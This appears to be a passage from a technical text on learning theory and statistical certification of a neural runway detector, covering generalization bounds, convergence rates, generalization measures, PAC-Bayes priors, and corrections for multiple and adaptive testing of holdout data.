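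The survey collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment. Safety was the most common type of guarantee. Of the labels given to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned mathematical models and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly, even when their systems used these networks. The survey did not aim to cover every field, but it found relatively few stated assumptions about perception or neural networks, and the runway detector depends on both a camera and a neural network.

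Li and colleagues call on researchers to describe and test their assumptions about sensing and perception, and they count a statement as an assumption only if it could prove false. An airline can monitor a statement such as "With the same camera and at the airports in the test, at most 2% of approaches in any month will take place in snow", and a single month's records can show that it is false. "Future flights will resemble past ones" is too vague to check in this way.

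## Learnability and convergence rates versus a guarantee at a given sample size

Even when the data meet every assumption, a theorem can support a certificate only if it gives a numerical bound for the sample the developers have. Some of the best-known theorems in learning theory describe only what happens with enough data, without specifying how much that is. Readers can mistake three kinds of statement based on these theorems for certificates.

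| Statement | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This class is learnable" | For every ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution D | How many examples, and how good the best model in the class is |
| "The error falls at rate 1/n" | The error is at most C/n for some constant C | The value of C, which may depend on D |
| "This method is consistent" | As n grows to infinity, the error approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve on D | How fast this happens, and how high that lowest error is |

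### How many examples a learnable class needs

The class must be restricted in some way, as in the earlier example of students' birthdays. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a general version for yes-or-no questions, called a "no free lunch" theorem. If there are more than twice as many possible inputs as training examples, every learning algorithm has a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some rule makes no errors on that distribution.

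For yes-or-no questions, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to d. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class of sine waves that has only one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

If no model in the class has to be perfect, the number of examples needed lies between

C₁ × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² and C₂ × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

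C₁ and C₂ are the same for every class and every distribution, but the theorem does not give their values. With d = 1,000,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the number of examples needed is 10 billion times an unknown constant. Every algorithm given fewer examples than the lower limit misses the target on at least one distribution, though not necessarily the same one for each algorithm. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on d.

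Other versions of the bound include the constants. A simplified one, without the small term for δ, limits the generalization gap to

√(d × ln(2n/d) / n).

For d = 1,000,000, which is modest for a neural network, this gives:

| Training images | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 55% |
| 100 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 8.7% |
| 10 billion | 3.1% |
| 124 billion | 1% |

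A camera that takes 10 images per second would need almost 400 years to record 124 billion images, and those images would not be independent. Developers who state only that the class is learnable have claimed nothing about a detector trained on 10 million images.

A detector from a class that is not learnable can still receive the running certificate, because the holdout test does not depend on the class. It is therefore also a mistake to conclude that a detector can't be certified because its class is not learnable.

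### Close to the best model in the class

*Agnostic* learning drops the assumption that some model in the class has zero true error. Its guarantee bounds the *excess error*, here the learned model's true error minus the lowest true error in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call that lowest error the *approximation error*. It does not depend on the sample size.

Training can meet a learnability guarantee and still return a useless detector. Suppose a class contains 100 runway detectors, one for each of 100 positions, and each always reports its own position whatever the image shows. This class is learnable because it is finite. By the agnostic formula for finite classes, about 166,000 images are enough to find a detector whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best, at 95% confidence. But if the runway is equally often in each position, even the best detector is wrong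 on 99% of images.

The developers would notice, because the training error would also be about 99%. The observed training error plus a numerical limit on the gap between training error and true error gives a limit on the true error. The statement that a class is agnostically learnable includes neither the training error nor a numerical limit on the gap.

### Consistent methods can be arbitrarily slow

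The lowest error any rule could achieve on D is the *Bayes error*, which can be well above zero. If 4% of images are so foggy that either of two strips is equally likely to be the runway, no rule can have an error below 2%.

A method is *universally consistent* if, for every distribution D, its expected error approaches the Bayes error as the sample size n grows. *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) gave the first proof that such methods exist. The result covers the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k stored examples most similar to the new input, provided that k grows with n but more slowly. With k fixed at 1, the error can converge to up to twice the Bayes error.

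This result is strong because it requires no model class and no assumption about how answers relate to inputs. But it gives no guarantee at any particular n. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the law of large numbers has the same limitation, which is why finite-sample bounds use results such as Hoeffding's inequality instead.

Devroye (1982) proved that no learning method has a convergence rate that holds for all distributions. For any method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress that this distribution does not depend on n. Collecting more data therefore does not get around the result.

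An invented case shows how this can happen. Imagine infinitely many airports, each with two parallel strips, one a runway and the other a taxiway. A coin flip has settled which is which at each airport, so the detector must learn every airport separately. Suppose the share of flights to airports beyond the k-th most common is

1 / (1 + log₁₀(k + 1)).

The n training images cover at most n airports. At the other airports, the detector does no better than chance, so its expected error, averaged over the coin flips, is at least half of those airports' share of flights.

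| Training images | Lowest possible expected error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 1 million | 7.1% |
| 1 billion | 5.0% |
| 10^49 | 1.0% |

A detector that memorizes the right strip at each airport is consistent here, because every airport eventually appears in the data and the error falls to zero. But reaching 1% error takes at least 10^49 images, and learning would be even slower if the share of rare airports shrank more slowly.

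Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, call it disappointing that no rule approaches the Bayes error at a specified rate for all distributions. Any rate therefore needs an assumption about the distribution D. The assumption may well be reasonable, since there are finitely many real airports and pilots do not find runways at random, but the developers still have to state it.

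### Rates whose constants depend on the distribution

A rate can hold for every distribution and still give no number, if its constants are allowed to change with D. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, distinguish two kinds of rate R:

- Uniform: there are an algorithm and constants C and c such that, for every D, expected error ≤ C × R(cn).
- Universal: there is an algorithm such that, for every D, there are constants C and c for which expected error ≤ C × R(cn).

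In both, D ranges over distributions for which the class contains models with error zero or arbitrarily close to zero.

A convergence rate can be much faster if its constants may depend on the distribution D than if the same constants must hold for every D. Suppose training chooses between a perfect detector and one that errs on a share p of images, and picks the bad one unless it errs on at least one of the n training images. The expected error is p × (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially in n for every fixed p. But at a given n, the worst value of p is 1/(n + 1), which gives an error of about 1/(2.7n). The uniform rate is therefore only 1/n, although no single distribution produces a 1/n curve.

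Bousquet and colleagues argue that uniform rates are too pessimistic because the worst distribution can change with every n, while in practice the source of the data stays the same as developers collect more of it. Antos and Lugosi had made the same complaint about worst-case lower bounds, but they also proved in 1998 that the uniform rate is sometimes realistic. They showed that for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d where, for any algorithm, some fixed distribution keeps the error near d/(2n) or higher at infinitely many sample sizes.

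Bousquet and colleagues prove that every nontrivial class of models has one of three universal rates: exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. A game determines which one applies. An opponent asks yes-or-no questions and declares every answer wrong, but some model in the class must always agree with all the declarations so far. If the opponent cannot keep this up forever, the rate is exponential. Otherwise, the opponent plays a harder game, asking one question in the first round, two in the second and so on. Every pattern of answers to each round must remain possible. If the opponent can continue this second game forever, learning can be arbitrarily slow, and if not, the rate is 1/n.

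*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends this to distributions on which no model in the class is perfect. The rates in the last column are for the excess error.

| Class | Rate if a model can be perfect | Rate without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, and the opponent cannot continue the first game forever | Exponential | Nearly exponential |
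| The opponent can continue the first game forever, but not the harder one | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n, by an unspecified margin |
| The opponent can continue both games forever | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The uniform agnostic rate for a class with finite VC dimension is 1/√n, so the universal rates are faster. But they are further from providing a guarantee at a given sample size, because developers would need to know the distribution D to calculate the constants.

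### Two exponential curves at n = 1,000

Two airlines each train a detector to tell the runway from the taxiway, as before, but now with 10,000 airports. The hypothesis class contains all 2^10,000 possible assignments of answers to airports. Each detector memorizes the answers for the airports in its training data and guesses on the rest.

Airline A flies equally often to 10 of the airports, and airline B flies equally often to all 10,000. If an airline flies to K airports, the chance that its next flight goes to one missing from the n training flights is (1 − 1/K)^n. The detector is wrong at half of those missing airports, so its expected error is ½ × (1 − 1/K)^n, which decreases exponentially with n for both airlines.

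| Training images | Expected error, airline A | Expected error, airline B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0013% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 in 10^46 | 45.2% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 18.4% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.0023% |

Airline A needs 38 images for an expected error of 1%, and airline B needs about 39,000. The statement that the error falls exponentially for every distribution is true of both, but at 1,000 images A's detector is almost certainly perfect and B's is little better than a coin flip. A test on 299 fresh images would quickly reveal B's high error.

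### The algorithm in the theorem and the algorithm in use

Many theorems concern *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which returns a model with the lowest training error in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the agnostic guarantee for ERM in three steps.

1. With enough data, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's training error is within ε/2 of its true error.
2. ERM returns a model whose training error is no higher than that of the best model in the class.
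3. The true error of the returned model is therefore at most ε above that of the best model.

The second step can fail for a neural network, because developers usually minimize a surrogate loss and stop before reaching its minimum. If the training error is ν above the lowest possible, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + ν. In the earlier example where minimizing the hinge loss selected the wrong model, ν is about 80 percentage points with a large sample.

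Developers rarely know the lowest possible training error, so they usually cannot calculate ν. They can if the network makes no errors on the training data, because ν is then zero and the training algorithm has performed exact ERM, whatever method it used. The first step holds for every model in the class, so its limit on the gap applies to the output of any algorithm, and only the comparison with the best model requires ERM.

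Even exact ERM may not achieve a universal rate. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class whose inputs come in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each rule answers "yes" on at least half of one group and "no" everywhere else. If the right answer is always "no", an ERM algorithm can still choose a rule that wrongly answers "yes" on half of a group it has barely sampled. With suitable group probabilities and an unlucky way of breaking ties, its error falls more slowly than any rate chosen in advance.

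The same class has an exponential universal rate. A learner can answer "no" everywhere until it sees a "yes", which identifies the group and leaves only finitely many rules. The class also has infinite VC dimension, so it is not uniformly learnable. A developer who quotes the exponential rate for this class must therefore show that the training algorithm achieves it. The general algorithms that Bousquet and colleagues construct use winning strategies from infinite games, and developers do not train runway detectors with them.

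### Choosing methods and planning data collection

Asymptotic results can still guide design. They show, for example, that a one-nearest-neighbour rule may never reach the Bayes error, while a k-nearest-neighbour rule will in the limit if k grows suitably with the sample size. Comparing rates alone is riskier because it ignores constants. A bound of 10,000/n falls faster than one of 1/√n, but at a million examples the first is 1% and the second is 0.1%. The first becomes lower only above 100 million examples.

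Rates also help developers decide how much data to collect. Halving an excess error takes twice as many examples at rate 1/n and four times as many at 1/√n. To find out which rate applies, developers can train on increasing amounts of data and measure each model's error on held-out images. Bousquet and colleagues describe this as the customary practice.

Suppose the test errors after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 images are 8%, 4% and 2%. The error halves with each doubling, which suggests a rate of 1/n, so 80,000 images would be a sensible plan for reaching 1%. If the errors are instead 8%, 5% and 3.5%, each doubling halves the distance to 2%. More images of the same kind would probably never reduce the error to 1%, and the money would be better spent on a richer model class or a sharper camera.

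Such forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Airline B's detector would be almost perfect with 100,000 images, but its developers might conclude that more data would hardly help, because its error falls only from 49.5% to 45.2% between 100 and 1,000 images.

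## Measures that predict test error versus bounds that certify it

Developers can also try to predict a detector's test error without new images by using the trained network and its training data to compute a *generalization measure*. This is a quantity that should rise and fall with the test error, such as the overall size of the weights. Many measures come from generalization bounds, often with the constants dropped, while others are supported only by experiments. A measure can rank models perfectly by test error without limiting the error of any of them, and a valid bound can rank them in the wrong order. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, nevertheless use "generalization bound" and "generalization measure" interchangeably.

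Suppose three runway detectors have true errors of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and a measure gives them the values 1, 2 and 3. The measure ranks the detectors correctly, but it would also do so if their true errors were 20%, 40% and 60%. A value of 1 therefore puts no upper limit on a detector's error.

Suppose two compressed detectors make no errors on a million training images. One fits in 10,000 bits and has a true error of 0.5%. The other needs 100,000 bits and has a true error of 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the earlier formula for compressed networks gives upper limits of 0.69% and 6.9% on their true errors. Both limits are correct, but the detector with the lower limit errs five times as often. Developers who need proof of an error below 1%, and have no holdout images, would still have to choose the less accurate detector.

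### Explaining, predicting and certifying

A quantity of this kind can have three uses, and each use requires something different.

| Requirement | To explain why networks generalize | To predict which network is better | To certify one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| It responds correctly to harder data, more data, a new architecture or a new training method | Yes | Only for the changes developers make | No |
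| It is close to the true error | Helpful | Only if they want a number as well as a ranking | Close enough to meet the required limit |
| It is cheap to compute | No | Yes | Affordable once |
| It comes with a proof | Helpful | No | Yes |

A holdout test is a very good way to certify a network's error, but it doesn't explain why the network generalizes. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, call it "essentially silent" as a theory, because its result depends on every detail of one network and one distribution. Bounds computed on training data often have the opposite problem. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, write that such bounds show which properties of a model help it generalize, but are too loose to evaluate deployed networks.

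### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues made the first large comparison of measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven training settings, including network depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values for each. They trained a network for each of the 3^7 = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained each network until its cross-entropy on the training data reached about 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could have predicted the generalization gap. Including repeats and networks trained on photographs of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and used them to compare about 40 measures.

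They scored each measure with *Kendall's τ*. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the network with the higher value of the measure also had the larger generalization gap. τ is the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it did not, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

| Measure | What it depends on | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | How much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 |
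| VC dimension | The network's architecture | −0.251 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | The size of the weights, and how much random change to them the network tolerates | 0.293 |
| Path norm | The products of weights along all paths through the network | 0.373 |
| Sharpness bound | The size of the weights, and how much worst-case change to them the network tolerates | 0.400 |
| Relative sharpness | How much worst-case change the network tolerates, in proportion to each weight | 0.484 |

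The VC dimension ranked networks in the wrong direction because deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps. The sharpness bound ranked the networks better than the PAC-Bayes bound did, although in theory it is always looser. The best measure in the table, relative sharpness, ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. It is a single ratio taken from the formula of a bound and is not itself a bound.

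A measure can also get a good τ just by reflecting network depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that such a measure, if otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this stricter score.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages still hide failures. They took pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers or three, and trained ten networks under each. They counted how often a measure predicted the larger gap for the wrong configuration. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by no more than the noise, leaving only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width.

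Researchers tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure was wrong every time on at least one pair of configurations. Some measures based on the size of the weights rose when small networks got more training data, although more data usually reduces the error.

This severe test suits a theory that claims to explain generalization everywhere, but developers may need a measure only for certain changes. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, for example. Still, an average can mislead developers about the one decision they face. A measure that is right about 19 kinds of change and always wrong about depth has an average accuracy of 95%, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to choose a depth.

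### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis examined whether measures stay stable when a network's performance is stable. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on small pictures of clothing. Between runs they changed only the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) or the learning rate (which sets the size of the updates).

The path norm started at about 100,000 on the smallest training sets with one optimizer, but was near 0.1 with another. Cutting the second optimizer's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million, after which it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error barely differed between the three set-ups. There were signs of this weakness in the earlier comparison by Jiang and colleagues, where the path norm had a τ of 0.934 among networks that differed in depth, but only 0.153 for the optimizer and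 0.049 for the learning rate.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when a different optimizer finds a network that gives different answers. But they prove that a measure based on the size of the weights can change greatly even when the answers stay the same. Many networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights. For such networks, they construct two training procedures that produce identical answers at every step, although the weights grow far larger in one.

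The underlying theorems still hold. A bound that covers all settings of the weights at once limits the error of both networks. Since the networks give the same answers, developers can use the smaller of the two limits for both.

A bound can be misused when people compute its value but ignore the conditions of its theorem. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss a bound for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, that grows with the size of the weights. The bound applies only if the classifier gives the right answer a score of at least 1 on every training example. Halving all the weights lowers the computed value without changing any answers, but some scores then fall below 1, so the theorem no longer applies.

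Stability alone does not make a measure informative either. Zhang and Louis found that parameter count was very stable, but its τ in the 2019 comparison was −0.175. A PAC-Bayes measure that was also fairly stable gave almost the same values for three image datasets of clearly different difficulty. Another PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, did track difficulty. That bound ignores how the network was trained, so it cannot distinguish between optimizers. It also covers a randomized predictor rather than the network that developers would deploy.

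Even a tight bound may explain little about why a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis examined the bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds so Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Much of each bound came from the compressed network's training error, which rose towards its test error as the training set grew, while the complexity term stayed almost flat. This is a good reason to doubt that the bounds explain generalization, but they still hold for the compressed networks.

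### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that one kind of improvement to generalization bounds is impossible. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every distribution.

One theorem applies when a model class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, as is common for large neural networks. Under these conditions, no estimate of the true error that uses only the class, the training data and the trained model can be reliably accurate to much better than 12.5 percentage points for every algorithm and distribution. Any such estimate falls short for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

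In the earlier example of students' birthdays, a model that fits the training data perfectly might be right about all the other students or wrong about all of them. The training data and the model are the same in both cases, but the true error is zero in the first and at least 50% in the second. A bound that allows for the second case is therefore at least 50 percentage points too high in the first.

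This result does not apply to a holdout test, because the test uses additional data. Knowing the training algorithm can help too. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same model, the model's training error is an excellent estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of rules well, no bound on its error can be tight for every distribution. In one such family, each rule's output depends on whether the number of ones among some chosen inputs is odd. For an algorithm that learns enough of these rules, no estimate is reliably accurate to within 25 percentage points on all distributions.

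Tight bounds are still possible for particular combinations of algorithm and distribution, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for those. They also acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their theorem covers. The theorem is a greater obstacle to explaining generalization than to certifying a network. Developers of a runway detector, for example, need a low limit on one network's error and don't need the same formula to be tight for other networks.

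### What the prior contributes

For PAC-Bayes bounds, Picard-Weibel and colleagues identify exactly what determines the best available guarantee. Imagine drawing many models from the prior and plotting a histogram of their training errors. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, this histogram, together with fixed quantities such as n and δ, determines the lowest limit that any posterior can achieve. In a bound due to Olivier Catoni, for example, the lowest limit is

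−λ × ln(average of e^(−R/λ) over the prior) + λ × ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ),

where R is a model's training error and λ is a number that the developers fix in advance. With λ = 0.01 and half of the prior weight on each model, this formula gives the 6.2% in the earlier example with two models. A class of networks with a billion weights would get the same 6.2% if half of its prior weight lay on perfect networks and half on networks that were wrong half the time. Nothing else about the networks matters.

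The average of the histogram is a poor guide to the limit. The average is 25% in the two-model example. A prior that puts all its weight on one model with a 10% training error has a lower average, but its limit is 15.5%. Prior weight on models with very low errors lowers the limit.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much weight Catoni's bound needs. To guarantee an error of 1.5% from 60,000 images at 96.5% confidence, the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10^−12 of its weight on models with a training error below 1.65%. That sounds easy, but they compare it with some possible priors for recognizing the ten handwritten digits:

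| How the prior chooses a model | Weight on models with an error below 1.65% |
|---|---|
| It sorts the images perfectly into ten groups, then assigns the ten digits to them at random | 2.8 × 10^−7 |
| It sorts them into 20 groups, each containing a single digit, then labels the groups at random | 1.9 × 10^−20 |
| It guesses at random on each image | Less than 10^−50,000 |

Only the first would meet the condition, so the prior must already contain a lot of knowledge about digits. Tighter bounds would require less weight. The theorem does not cover some PAC-Bayes bounds, such as those that use the variance of the losses.

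Picard-Weibel and colleagues also examined 14 published results that used priors trained on part of the data. In 13 of them, an ordinary test bound computed on the remaining data gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. The PAC-Bayes guarantees are valid, but they mostly confirm that the prior already generalized and don't explain how.

### Measuring a predictor's own errors

Good predictors can still save developers a lot of work. Jiang and colleagues compared their measures with a baseline, which was each network's true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. For a network with a 15% error, a test on about 320 new images would be equally noisy. Among networks that differed in one setting, relative sharpness had an average τ of 0.516 and the baseline 0.487. Relative sharpness thus ranked these networks about as well as a small holdout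 test might, without using any new images. Over all pairs of networks, the baseline did much better, with a τ of 0.714 against 0.484.

Developers could use such a measure to decide which of many candidates to test fully, although the choice can affect later guarantees, as the next section explains. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) reports that measures have also helped researchers develop methods for tuning individual layers of a network.

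Developers can also certify a rule that predicts error from a measure. Suppose the rule is that a detector with a measure below 1 has a true error below 2%. They independently train 299 detectors with measures below 1 and find that the rule holds for all of them. By the same calculation as in the running certificate, they can say with 95% confidence that the rule fails for at most 1% of such detectors.

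This is a marginal guarantee over detectors that come from the same training process. It may not hold if the optimizer changes, and if the rule is wrong about a particular detector, the guarantee does not limit that detector's error. It also requires many labelled images, because the developers must establish the true error of each of the 299 detectors, whereas they need only 299 images to certify a single detector directly.

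## Choosing models and bounds after seeing the data

The running certificate assumes that the developers brought one finished detector to the test. Suppose they bring 100 instead, each with a true error of 1.5%, run them all on the same 299 images and keep one that makes no errors. A single detector of this kind passes with probability 0.985^299, or about 1.1%. If the detectors make their mistakes independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

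1 − (1 − 0.0109)^100 = about 67%.

The developers obtain a certificate two times in three, and every certificate they obtain is false. Their calculation is correct for one detector but ignores the other 99.

The union bound corrects this. For an overall confidence of 95%, each of the 100 tests can have a failure probability of at most 0.05%, so a detector must make no errors on 757 images to pass. The chance that any of the 100 bad detectors passes is then about 0.1%. With only 299 images, developers can still certify a detector that made no errors, but the upper bound on its error rate rises from 1% to 2.5%.

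Another repair is sample splitting, in which the developers choose a detector on 299 images and certify it on 299 fresh ones. This takes 598 images instead of 757, but only the chosen detector is tested on the fresh images.

### What developers must fix in advance

A training-set bound already accounts for choosing a model from the class after seeing the data, but not for changing the class itself.

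| Choice | Holdout test | Training-set bound |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or PAC-Bayes posterior | Before the data | After the data |
| Model class, and the weights or prior on it | Does not matter | Before |
| Theorem, and its free parameters | Before | Before |
| Confidence parameter δ | Before | Before |
| Number of examples, or the rule for stopping | Before | Before |
| Error tolerance ε | Before, for a pass-or-fail test | Usually calculated from the data |

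Developers can break these rules without the certificate showing it. This often happens when they tune *hyperparameters*, settings such as the number of layers in a network. Suppose each of ten network designs gives a class of 2^20 models. The developers train all ten designs on the same images, keep one that fits perfectly and apply the finite-class formula to that design alone, which requires 1,686 images. But they searched 10 × 2^20 models, which requires 1,917. If they listed the ten designs beforehand, correcting for the search takes only 231 more images. If they invented later designs after seeing how earlier ones performed, the list must include every design they might have invented, and using a fresh holdout set is simpler.

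### Several bounds, priors and tolerances

Developers may also calculate three bounds, each valid at 95% confidence, and report the smallest. The union bound then guarantees only 85% confidence. Calculating each bound with a failure probability of δ/3, where δ = 0.05, restores the 95% guarantee.

This correction is sometimes unnecessary. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) takes the smaller of two upper limits, one due to Hoeffding and one to Bentkus, without correcting for the choice. This is valid because both are limits on the same probability, that of seeing an empirical error as low as the observed one. A compression bound and a PAC-Bayes bound are not related in this way, so choosing the smaller of them still requires the correction.

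Choosing a bound's free parameter after seeing the data has the same effect as choosing among bounds. In the earlier example with two models, Catoni's bound gave a limit of 6.2% with λ = 0.01. If the developers want to pick the best of ten values of λ, the union bound raises the limit at λ = 0.01 to 8.5%.

A PAC-Bayes bound can be meaningless if the prior is chosen using the data used to compute the bound. For example, the earlier lookup table is right only on its training images, here 10,000 of them. If the developers put all the prior weight on it after seeing those images, the KL divergence is zero and the simple PAC-Bayes bound is 2.0%, although the true error could be close to 100%.

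One valid fix is to build the prior on part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. Training can still use all the data, because the posterior may depend on both parts. But Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that tight bounds usually need a prior with a small spread, which keeps the posterior close to that prior, so hardly any learning happens after the prior is built.

Developers can instead list a grid of priors in advance and account for the choice with a union bound, as Dziugaite and Roy did in 2017. With 5,000 examples, no training errors and a KL divergence of 100, choosing among 100 priors raises the simple bound only from 10.4% to 10.6%.

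Setting ε after seeing the results is subtler. Suppose the detector misses one of the 299 images, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 1.6%. The developers can report that limit at 95% confidence if they had planned to report whatever limit the method gave. But if the aircraft needs an error rate below 1%, the test does not establish that the detector meets that requirement, and no theorem justifies relaxing the requirement to 1.6%.

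Keeping ε at 1% and lowering the confidence instead is worse. After one error, the same calculation supports "at most 1%" at 80% confidence. Developers who always do this will certify every detector. If a detector's true error is 1.5%, every such certificate for it is false, regardless of the stated confidence.

### Testing again and stopping early

Developers whose detector fails may change it slightly and test it on 299 new images. If every version has a true error just above 1%, each attempt has almost a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts the chance of at least one false certificate exceeds 50%. To allow for retests, the developers can divide δ in advance, with 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first attempt then needs 368 images without an error, and each later attempt needs about 69 more than the last.

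The stopping rule matters even for a single detector. If the developers keep testing until they see 299 right answers in a row, a detector with a 1.5% error rate will reach that streak after about 6,000 images on average.

An *anytime-valid* test lets the developers check the results after every image and stop whenever they like. One such test works as follows.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each right answer, multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, which is about 1.008. After each wrong answer, multiply it by 0.002/0.01, which is 0.2.
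3. Certify an error of at most 1% if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. If the error rate is higher, the average multiplier is below 1, so a bad detector's score does not grow on average. The chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

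A detector that makes no errors passes after 373 images instead of 299, but an error no longer ends the test. Each error instead requires about 200 more correct answers. Before the test, the developers must guess a good detector's error rate, here 0.002. A poor guess makes the test longer but does not invalidate it.

### Learn then Test

Developers often have to choose a setting for a frozen model, such as the confidence below which the runway software gives no marking. Learn then Test certifies settings from a list. For each setting, the developers calculate a *p-value*, an upper limit on the probability of results at least as good as those observed if the setting's true error were above ε. With no errors on n images, the p-value is (1 − ε)^n, as in the running certificate.

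The developers must fix ε, δ and the list of settings before seeing the calibration data. The method then returns a set of certified settings, and the probability that any of them has an error above ε is at most δ. The developers may use the same images to choose among these settings, for example by picking the one that gives the most markings. The earlier examples of choosing a controller's safe set from calibration samples need a correction of this kind.

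With the union bound, a list of 100 settings again requires 757 images without an error. *Fixed sequence testing* can require as few as 299 for all 100 settings, because it tests each one at the full 5% level. The developers order the settings in advance, usually from the most to the least cautious, and stop at the first failure. They can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

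The order affects only how useful the result is. If the first setting on the list fails, the developers certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points and dividing δ among them, or using separate data to find a good order. Their method also works when a more cautious setting sometimes increases the loss, a case that the conformal risk control described earlier does not cover.

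### Reusing one holdout set

All these corrections need a list of candidates that does not depend on the test images. In practice, developers look at a score, change the model and test it on the same images again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the effect of this *adaptive* reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label from a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. They kept the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

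The damage depends on how much the developers learn from each test. Suppose they hear only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Every reply before that is "fail", so they could have written down in advance what they would try after each failure. The list of attempts therefore does not depend on the images, and 757 images are enough for 100 attempts. If they instead see which images the detector got wrong, they can store the right answers for those images and pass on the second attempt.

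More generally, if k bits can describe all the feedback, there are at most 2^k possible feedback histories, and a union bound can cover them. Ten bits of feedback before the final test raise the number of test images required from 299 to 988.

Dwork and colleagues limit feedback differently, with an algorithm called *Thresholdout*. It compares a model's average loss on the training data with its average loss on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set.

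In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a method for competitions such as those on Kaggle, where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant can submit random guesses, keep those that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers then score much better than chance on the leaderboard, but not on other data. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of this attack, the Ladder's scores showed only a small bias.

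The table shows how many adaptive queries each approach supports with n holdout examples. A query here is a request to evaluate one model.

| Approach | Number of queries k |
|---|---|
| Reporting every score almost exactly | Well below n, because the error can grow as √(k/n) |
| Efficient algorithms that answer every query | About n² |
| Thresholdout | Exponentially many in n, if fewer than about n² overfit the training data |
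| The Ladder | Exponentially many in n, with an error in the best score of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) |

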